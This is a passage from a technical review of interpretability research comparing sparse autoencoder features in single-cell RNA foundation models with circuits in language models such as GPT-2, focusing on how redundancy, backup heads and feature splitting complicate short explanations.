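Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, developed a more direct way to find the genes behind a feature, which they call a concept. They trained autoencoders on whole-cell representations from scGPT and from scVI, a smaller model. Their method asks which genes distinguish a cell that activates a concept from a similar cell that does not:

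1. Choose a cell *x* that strongly activates the concept.
2. Find the most similar cell *x*′, according to the model, that does not activate it. This is the counterfactual cell.
3. Replace one gene's value in *x* with its value in *x*′ and measure how far the concept's activation falls.
4. Restore the gene and repeat for every other gene.

If *c* is the concept's activation, the score of gene *g* is

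a_g = c(x) − c(x with gene *g* taken from x′)

The team averaged the scores over ten cells, with three counterfactuals per cell. Using a similar cell as the counterfactual helps exclude genes that merely mark the cell type. If the concept is "activated T cell", for instance, the counterfactual will probably be a resting T cell, so general T cell genes will have similar values in both and score close to zero.

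Replacing the top-scoring genes reduced a concept's activation faster than replacing the genes whose expression differed most. This is expected, because the method chooses genes by the effect of replacing them, but it confirms that large differences in expression are a poor guide to which genes the model uses.

The method changes one gene at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it gives two interchangeable genes a score of zero each. If a concept depends slightly on each of 200 genes, every score may fall below the cutoff that Claye and colleagues used. They found more than three influential genes for most concepts, but redundancy could have hidden many others. Replacing a whole gene program at once would help reveal them.

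An immunologist then judged 20 random concepts and 20 random neurons from each model, without knowing which were which. In both models, the concepts were easier to interpret than the neurons. The immunologist recognised cell types, such as cytotoxic lymphocytes, and processes, such as the movement of cells towards a chemical signal. But for nearly half of the concepts, neither the expert nor an automated pathway analysis could find an interpretation. The study used only one expert, so it cannot show whether another would have given the concepts the same names.

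The concepts kept most of the information that a simple classifier needs. A logistic regression identified cell types with an accuracy of 0.86 using scGPT's concepts and 0.87 using its neurons. For the stage of cell division, the scores were 0.49 and 0.48. Concepts with large weights in the second task often had recognisable cell-division genes, but the neurons did not.

### Split and merged signals

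*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict gene regulation from DNA sequence, and reports that single autoencoder features often capture "fragmented or merged signals" instead of well-defined biological concepts. Researchers have found the same problems in language models, where they call them feature splitting and absorption. The example of the dividing T cell shows one way merging can happen, since a single combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones.

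If an autoencoder splits a gene program into several features, each feature may look minor, much as co-regulated genes look minor when attribution is diluted across them. If it merges two programs into one feature, a name based on that feature's top genes may describe only one of the programs.

Results from single-cell models also suggest that the boundaries between features are partly arbitrary. Schuster trained autoencoders on multiDGD, a small model of bone marrow cells, and on Geneformer's representations of the same cells. Every annotation found for multiDGD's features also appeared for Geneformer's, but the individual features matched poorly between the two models.

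Claye and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on two collections of immune cells. Some concepts had close matches, which could have the same meaning even when their gene lists differed. One pair had no top-ten genes in common, but the genes came from the same family. Concepts from scGPT were less stable than those from scVI, perhaps because the two collections shared only 250 of scGPT's input genes. As with pathways, comparing meanings showed agreement that comparing gene lists missed, though almost any two features can seem to agree if they are named loosely enough.

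Nagai and colleagues point out that researchers usually interpret features through indirect evidence such as annotations and correlations. They recommend virtual perturbation experiments, in which researchers change a model's input in a controlled way and check whether a feature responds to a specific mechanism. For a single-cell model, a researcher could change one program while holding another fixed and see which features respond.

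### Pruning scGPT to a few genes

In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested how much of a model's ability remains when only its easily interpreted parts are kept. Kendiukhov extracted from scGPT a matrix of attention weights that captures how blood cells develop, without using a sparse autoencoder. A small trained layer uses the matrix to place cells on a map of development, and simple classifiers identify their type and stage. Kendiukhov compressed the matrix in several steps, retraining the layer and classifiers each time, and compared each version with the full extracted model on eight measures of accuracy.

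| Version | Size | Measures significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 5.9 MB | 0 of 8 |
| 64 factors | 0.73 MB | 5 of 8 |
| 32 factors | 0.37 MB | 6 of 8 |
| 16 factors with 60 input and 60 output genes each | 0.12 MB | 7 of 8 |

A factor here is a pattern that links a weighted set of input genes to a weighted set of output genes. The smallest version has 1,920 active weights, compared with 1.44 million in the full matrix for one attention head.

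Pruning preserved the main biological themes. When Kendiukhov removed factors one at a time from the 64-factor version, four of them accounted for 66% of the total loss of accuracy. Their genes pointed to recognisable distinctions, such as B cells versus T cells. The same four factors accounted for 69% of the loss in the smallest version, even though its accuracy had fallen to about the level of simple baselines.

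The four factors were not enough on their own. When Kendiukhov kept only those four out of 64, accuracy at identifying the main branches of blood development fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and all eight measures became significantly worse. The other 60 factors had small individual effects but mattered together.

A short explanation left out more on some tasks than on others. Two factors retained 95% of the score for telling monocytes from macrophages, so naming just those two would describe that decision fairly well. For telling two kinds of T cell apart, the best combination of the four main factors retained only 83%.

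## Do sparse circuits capture what language models compute?

Sparse circuits capture part of what language models compute, but the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour can leave out other parts of the model that would also produce it. This is the same argument as the one over short gene lists, with attention heads and learned features in place of genes. Researchers can train a model to have much smaller circuits, though it then needs more computing power or is less accurate, and this doesn't show that ordinary models work the same way.

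### Three tests for a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and their connections that carries out some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that are responsible for most of this behaviour. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from it, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

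To test a circuit, the team switched off every other head by replacing its output with an average. The average came from similar sentences with three unrelated names, so it kept the grammar but not the information about which name was repeated. They then measured *F*, the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. If *M* is the whole model and *C* the circuit, the three tests are:

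- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so the two still match after both lose the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every part *v* there is some *K* for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every part matters in at least one situation.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. As an explanation of the model, C₁ alone is faithful but not complete. If we remove C₁ from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty, but the model still answers correctly using C₂. The two circuits together pass all three tests, because each part of one circuit becomes necessary once the other is removed.

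"Minimality" is therefore looser here than in a minimal sufficient subset, which would contain only one of the two circuits. The criterion keeps any part that matters in some context, much as all-relevant selection keeps weakly relevant genes, so a circuit that passes all three tests is closer to a complete list of the relevant parts than to a short list.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the name instead. The team added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the removal, so it was hard to tell from the intact model what the others could do. The researchers suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but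 they did not test this.

The full circuit achieved 87% of the model's score, a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had a gap of only 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, but it did badly on completeness when the researchers removed random parts or whole classes of head.

The full circuit passed those easier tests. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some for which the circuit's score and the model's differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Even with the backups included, the circuit and the model can respond very differently to the same damage.

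Backup heads resemble paralogs such as TRA2A and TRA2B more than co-regulated genes, because they compensate for a loss. Whether backup heads belong in an explanation depends on its purpose. The main heads may be enough to explain how the intact model finds the name, but someone who plans to remove a behaviour by editing the model also needs the backups, or the edit may fail.

### Why single removals mislead

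A method that removes one part at a time would give both identical circuits a score of zero, as leave-one-out does for two interchangeable genes.

GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern in its MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP except the first, but could no longer do it when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The later MLPs aren't necessarily duplicates, since each may contribute a little, but testing them only one at a time would have made each of them look dispensable.

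Testing combinations solves the problem in principle. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete causal account of *n* parts requires an intervention on each of their 2ⁿ subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the heads alone would require more than 10⁴³ runs.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the explanation. At OpenAI, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and could not easily spread a concept across many places.

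They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that kept the error below a fixed level with every other part held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, a second records whether a mark is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Another circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.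 A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than its small size, because a small circuit can still be wrong.

The team also removed each circuit from the otherwise intact model, which badly damaged performance. This is the completeness test with *K* equal to the whole circuit. It rules out an intact second circuit like C₂ but not partial backups, which would show up only if the researchers removed smaller sets. For the nesting task, they also merged a few apparently redundant nodes by hand. They considered this harmless but warned that merging can hide other functions of the nodes.

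Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. On harder tasks, some concepts were still "smeared across a number of nodes".

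*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

None of this shows that a dense model contains the same circuits, just as a lasso's short gene list does not describe an equally accurate ridge regression. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to relate the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges can therefore locate a signal that both models use, but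 two examples do not establish that the circuits match.

### Thinning out attention in a finished model

A cheaper approach starts from an existing model. An attention head draws information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), and Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each of these links. They then continued training, with the aim

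minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

where E|Aₗ| is the expected number of open gates in layer *l*, CE is the usual prediction loss, and τ is the highest loss allowed. The pressure to close gates grows while the model is within the limit and eases when it is not.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss allowed after training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
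| Attention links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the allowed loss. A rise of 0.02 in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average, and a rise of 0.04 means about 4% less. Performance still falls, but much less than with sparse weights.

On a letter-sequence copying task, nine heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the standard tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between parts.

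Draye and colleagues also traced how one learned feature in GPT-2 influences another through attention. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (links between two tokens within a head) and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original model to account for 90% of the attribution. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

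The comparison of circuit sizes may overstate how much smaller the sparse models' circuits are. The team ranked parts by patching one at a time, then added them in that order until they explained 90% of the behaviour. If the original GPT-2 has more redundant heads than the sparse models, this method would rank those heads too low and need more parts to reach 90%. The original model may therefore have a circuit smaller than 61 heads that the ranking did not find. The training also made only attention sparse, so some of the computation may have moved to the MLPs.

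Draye and colleagues suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to work without most of its attention links, but not that those links were unused before.

### Features that split and absorb

Attention heads often have several functions, so many researchers build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead. *Position* (2025), which supports using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, reports that enforcing sparsity often makes each feature capture a single concept. Critics reply that this also distorts the features.

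One distortion is splitting, where a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examined features for the first letter of a word. A simple classifier for the letter L did much better with two features than with one, a sign that the signal had split, while for N a second feature made little difference. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

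Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". The word "lion" should activate both. But if the "lion" feature also includes the direction for L, that feature is enough on its own and the sparsity penalty is lower. The general feature then doesn't activate on "lion", and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter. Wider and sparser autoencoders had higher rates of absorption.

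Feature splitting resembles dilution, as it does in single-cell models. Feature absorption is more like what a lasso does to correlated genes, because the method uses one fewer term when one feature also represents another.

### When the sparsity setting is wrong

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when an autoencoder is allowed to use too few features. They simulated activations from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average, and trained autoencoders that used 5, 11 or 18 at a time. With 11, the autoencoder recovered the true features exactly. With 18, it learned many correct features and some mixtures. With 5, every feature it learned was mixed with others, which were added if they tended to occur with that feature and subtracted if they tended not to.

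The autoencoder learns the wrong features because they reconstruct the data better. With only five features allowed, the correct dictionary had an average squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the incorrect one learned in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few features are allowed, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. So researchers who choose the autoencoder with the smallest error at a given sparsity may reject the correct one.

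The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the researchers looked for the sparsity setting at which the dictionary's entries overlapped least. In two small models, overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features per token. Simple classifiers that used the features also performed best at around 200. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100, which suggests that they are too sparse.

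The overlap measure is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a reason not to treat all overlap as error. They measure the interaction between two features as

I_ij = (d_i · d_j) E[z_i z_j]

where *d* is a feature's direction and *z* its strength. Two features can point in similar directions without interacting if they are never active together. If they are active together, their contributions may reinforce each other. This is a useful correction, but reinforcement in this sense does not make the features accurate.

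Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure especially for biological models, which often lack labelled tests. The autoencoders for Geneformer, for example, allowed 32 features per gene. A good setting for a language model may not suit Geneformer, but neat features don't show that 32 is harmless.

### Features that are almost always on

Autoencoders are designed to learn sparse features, but they also produce "dense" ones, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and are hard to name. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the autoencoder produces these features as an accident of its training. They deleted the dense features' directions from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense features. Deleting the directions of an equal number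 of sparse features did not have this effect, so the dense signal was in the model's activations.

Several of these features had identifiable roles. Some tracked position in a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction, and others promoted words beginning with a particular letter. Removing one feature changed the model's confidence in its next word far more than removing random features did.

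A few features seemed to change their meaning with the text. When the researchers strengthened one of these features, a language model acting as judge could usually match the result to a topic from the same passage. When given examples from other passages, it answered "unclear" in 53% to 80% of cases. No fixed name would describe such a feature, even if the list of features was short.

An explanation that omits dense features to stay short may therefore omit part of the computation. But dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, with each pair representing the positive and negative sides of a single quantity. So the activations may contain fewer dense signals than the dictionary has dense features.

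### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had 536 valid interpretations, meaning different ways to assign logic gates to its neurons.

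The median number of interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces a second perfect circuit, and the search tested only whether a circuit gave the right answers, not whether it was complete. Choosing the sparsest circuit would remove many of the extras. Méloux and colleagues doubt that it would resolve the disagreement, because a circuit is not obviously a truer explanation than a completely different one with one more node. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one circuit.

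They also give the pragmatic reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it predicts what the model will do or lets someone control it. They concede that toy networks may differ from large language models, but add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Redundancy also seems to be a problem for sparse circuits in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes non-unique and redundant explanations as a challenge to the idea that a model has one canonical decomposition. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families, using questions that require combining two facts. Often more than one subset was sufficient, and this was more common when the model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. How far a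 short explanation can be trusted may therefore vary from one question to the next.

### Different parts or different mechanisms?

Two circuits can share few parts and still do the same thing, just as two gene signatures can share few genes and still measure cell division. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that this is common. In language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, it found that changing the input examples led the search to circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. On this view, the search picks one of many equivalent circuits, so different parts are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

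*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that circuits from different variants of one task shared few connections, and that a circuit from one variant could perform poorly on another. It concludes that a model may use different mechanisms for examples of the same task, and proposes grouping the examples before looking for circuits.

The two results are compatible, because they may come from different tasks and kinds of variation. Comparing the names of their parts can't show whether the two circuits are alternatives, but running each circuit on the other's examples can. If both still work, they are probably alternatives, and if they fail, no single list of parts could describe the whole task.

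### Ranking parts at every size

Most methods for finding circuits require a decision about size. Matryoshka attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls, instead learns one ranking in which every smaller circuit sits inside the next larger one. The parts can be heads, neurons or autoencoder features. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Pick a random budget *k*, the number of parts to keep.
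2. Turn the parts' scores *s* into weights between 0 and 1, using σ(s + c), where σ is an S-shaped function and *c* is chosen so that the weights add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on a sentence, mixing each part's normal activation with its activation on a contrasting sentence. The lower the weight, the more of the contrasting activation goes in.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model's answer stays closer to the normal one.

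If three heads have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of one gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of two gives them weights of about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Raising the budget increases every weight but keeps their order. Because the budget varies during training, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits. After a single step of training, the scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves on it.

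Matryoshka attribution came first on a public benchmark for locating circuits, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve. A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the partial circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, which is odd for a measure of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They add a second measure, "compactness", which counts correct answers and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, the method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of model part.

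Nesting avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it can't always give the best circuit at every size. Suppose head A does 60% of a task alone, while heads B and C do all of it together and nothing separately. The best single head is then A, but the best pair is B and C. Such cases may be rare in practice. Two older methods that Arora and colleagues trained separately at each size also found nearly nested circuits.

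The ranking could still underrate redundant parts. Once the first of two interchangeable heads is in the circuit, adding the second doesn't improve the answer, so training does little to raise its rank. Finding every head that can perform the task would still require removing the top-ranked ones and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backup heads.

### Where the comparison with genes breaks down

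Redundancy causes the same problems for circuits as for genes. A small set of components can be sufficient without being complete, removing components one at a time can miss substitutes, and two lists with little in common can reflect the same mechanism.

An explanation of a gene expression model involves two systems, the model and the cell, and it can be faithful to one and wrong about the other. An explanation of a language model involves only the model, and researchers can switch off any attention head, rerun the model on exactly the same sentence, and see what changes. If two heads are always active together but only one affects the output, switching them off separately will usually show which one it is. Expression data alone cannot distinguish a regulator from a gene that merely follows it. Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 interventions, while testing all pairs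 of human genes would take about 200 million experiments, each with measurement noise.

Interventions on a network can mislead too. Replacing an attention head's output with an average may put the model in a state that no real sentence produces, much as interventional Shapley values can combine feature values from two patients into a profile that no patient could have. The result also depends on which sentences are used to compute the average, so Wang and colleagues used sentences with unrelated names.

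The units of analysis are less well defined in language models than in biology. Different laboratories can study the same gene, but training an autoencoder twice on the same model can produce two different dictionaries of features. Even with perfect access to the activations, a researcher still has to choose what to count as a unit.

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues could inspect every neuron and test every circuit in their XOR network, and they still found 85 circuits that worked. More experiments could reveal which genes cause a disease, but everything in this network had already been measured.
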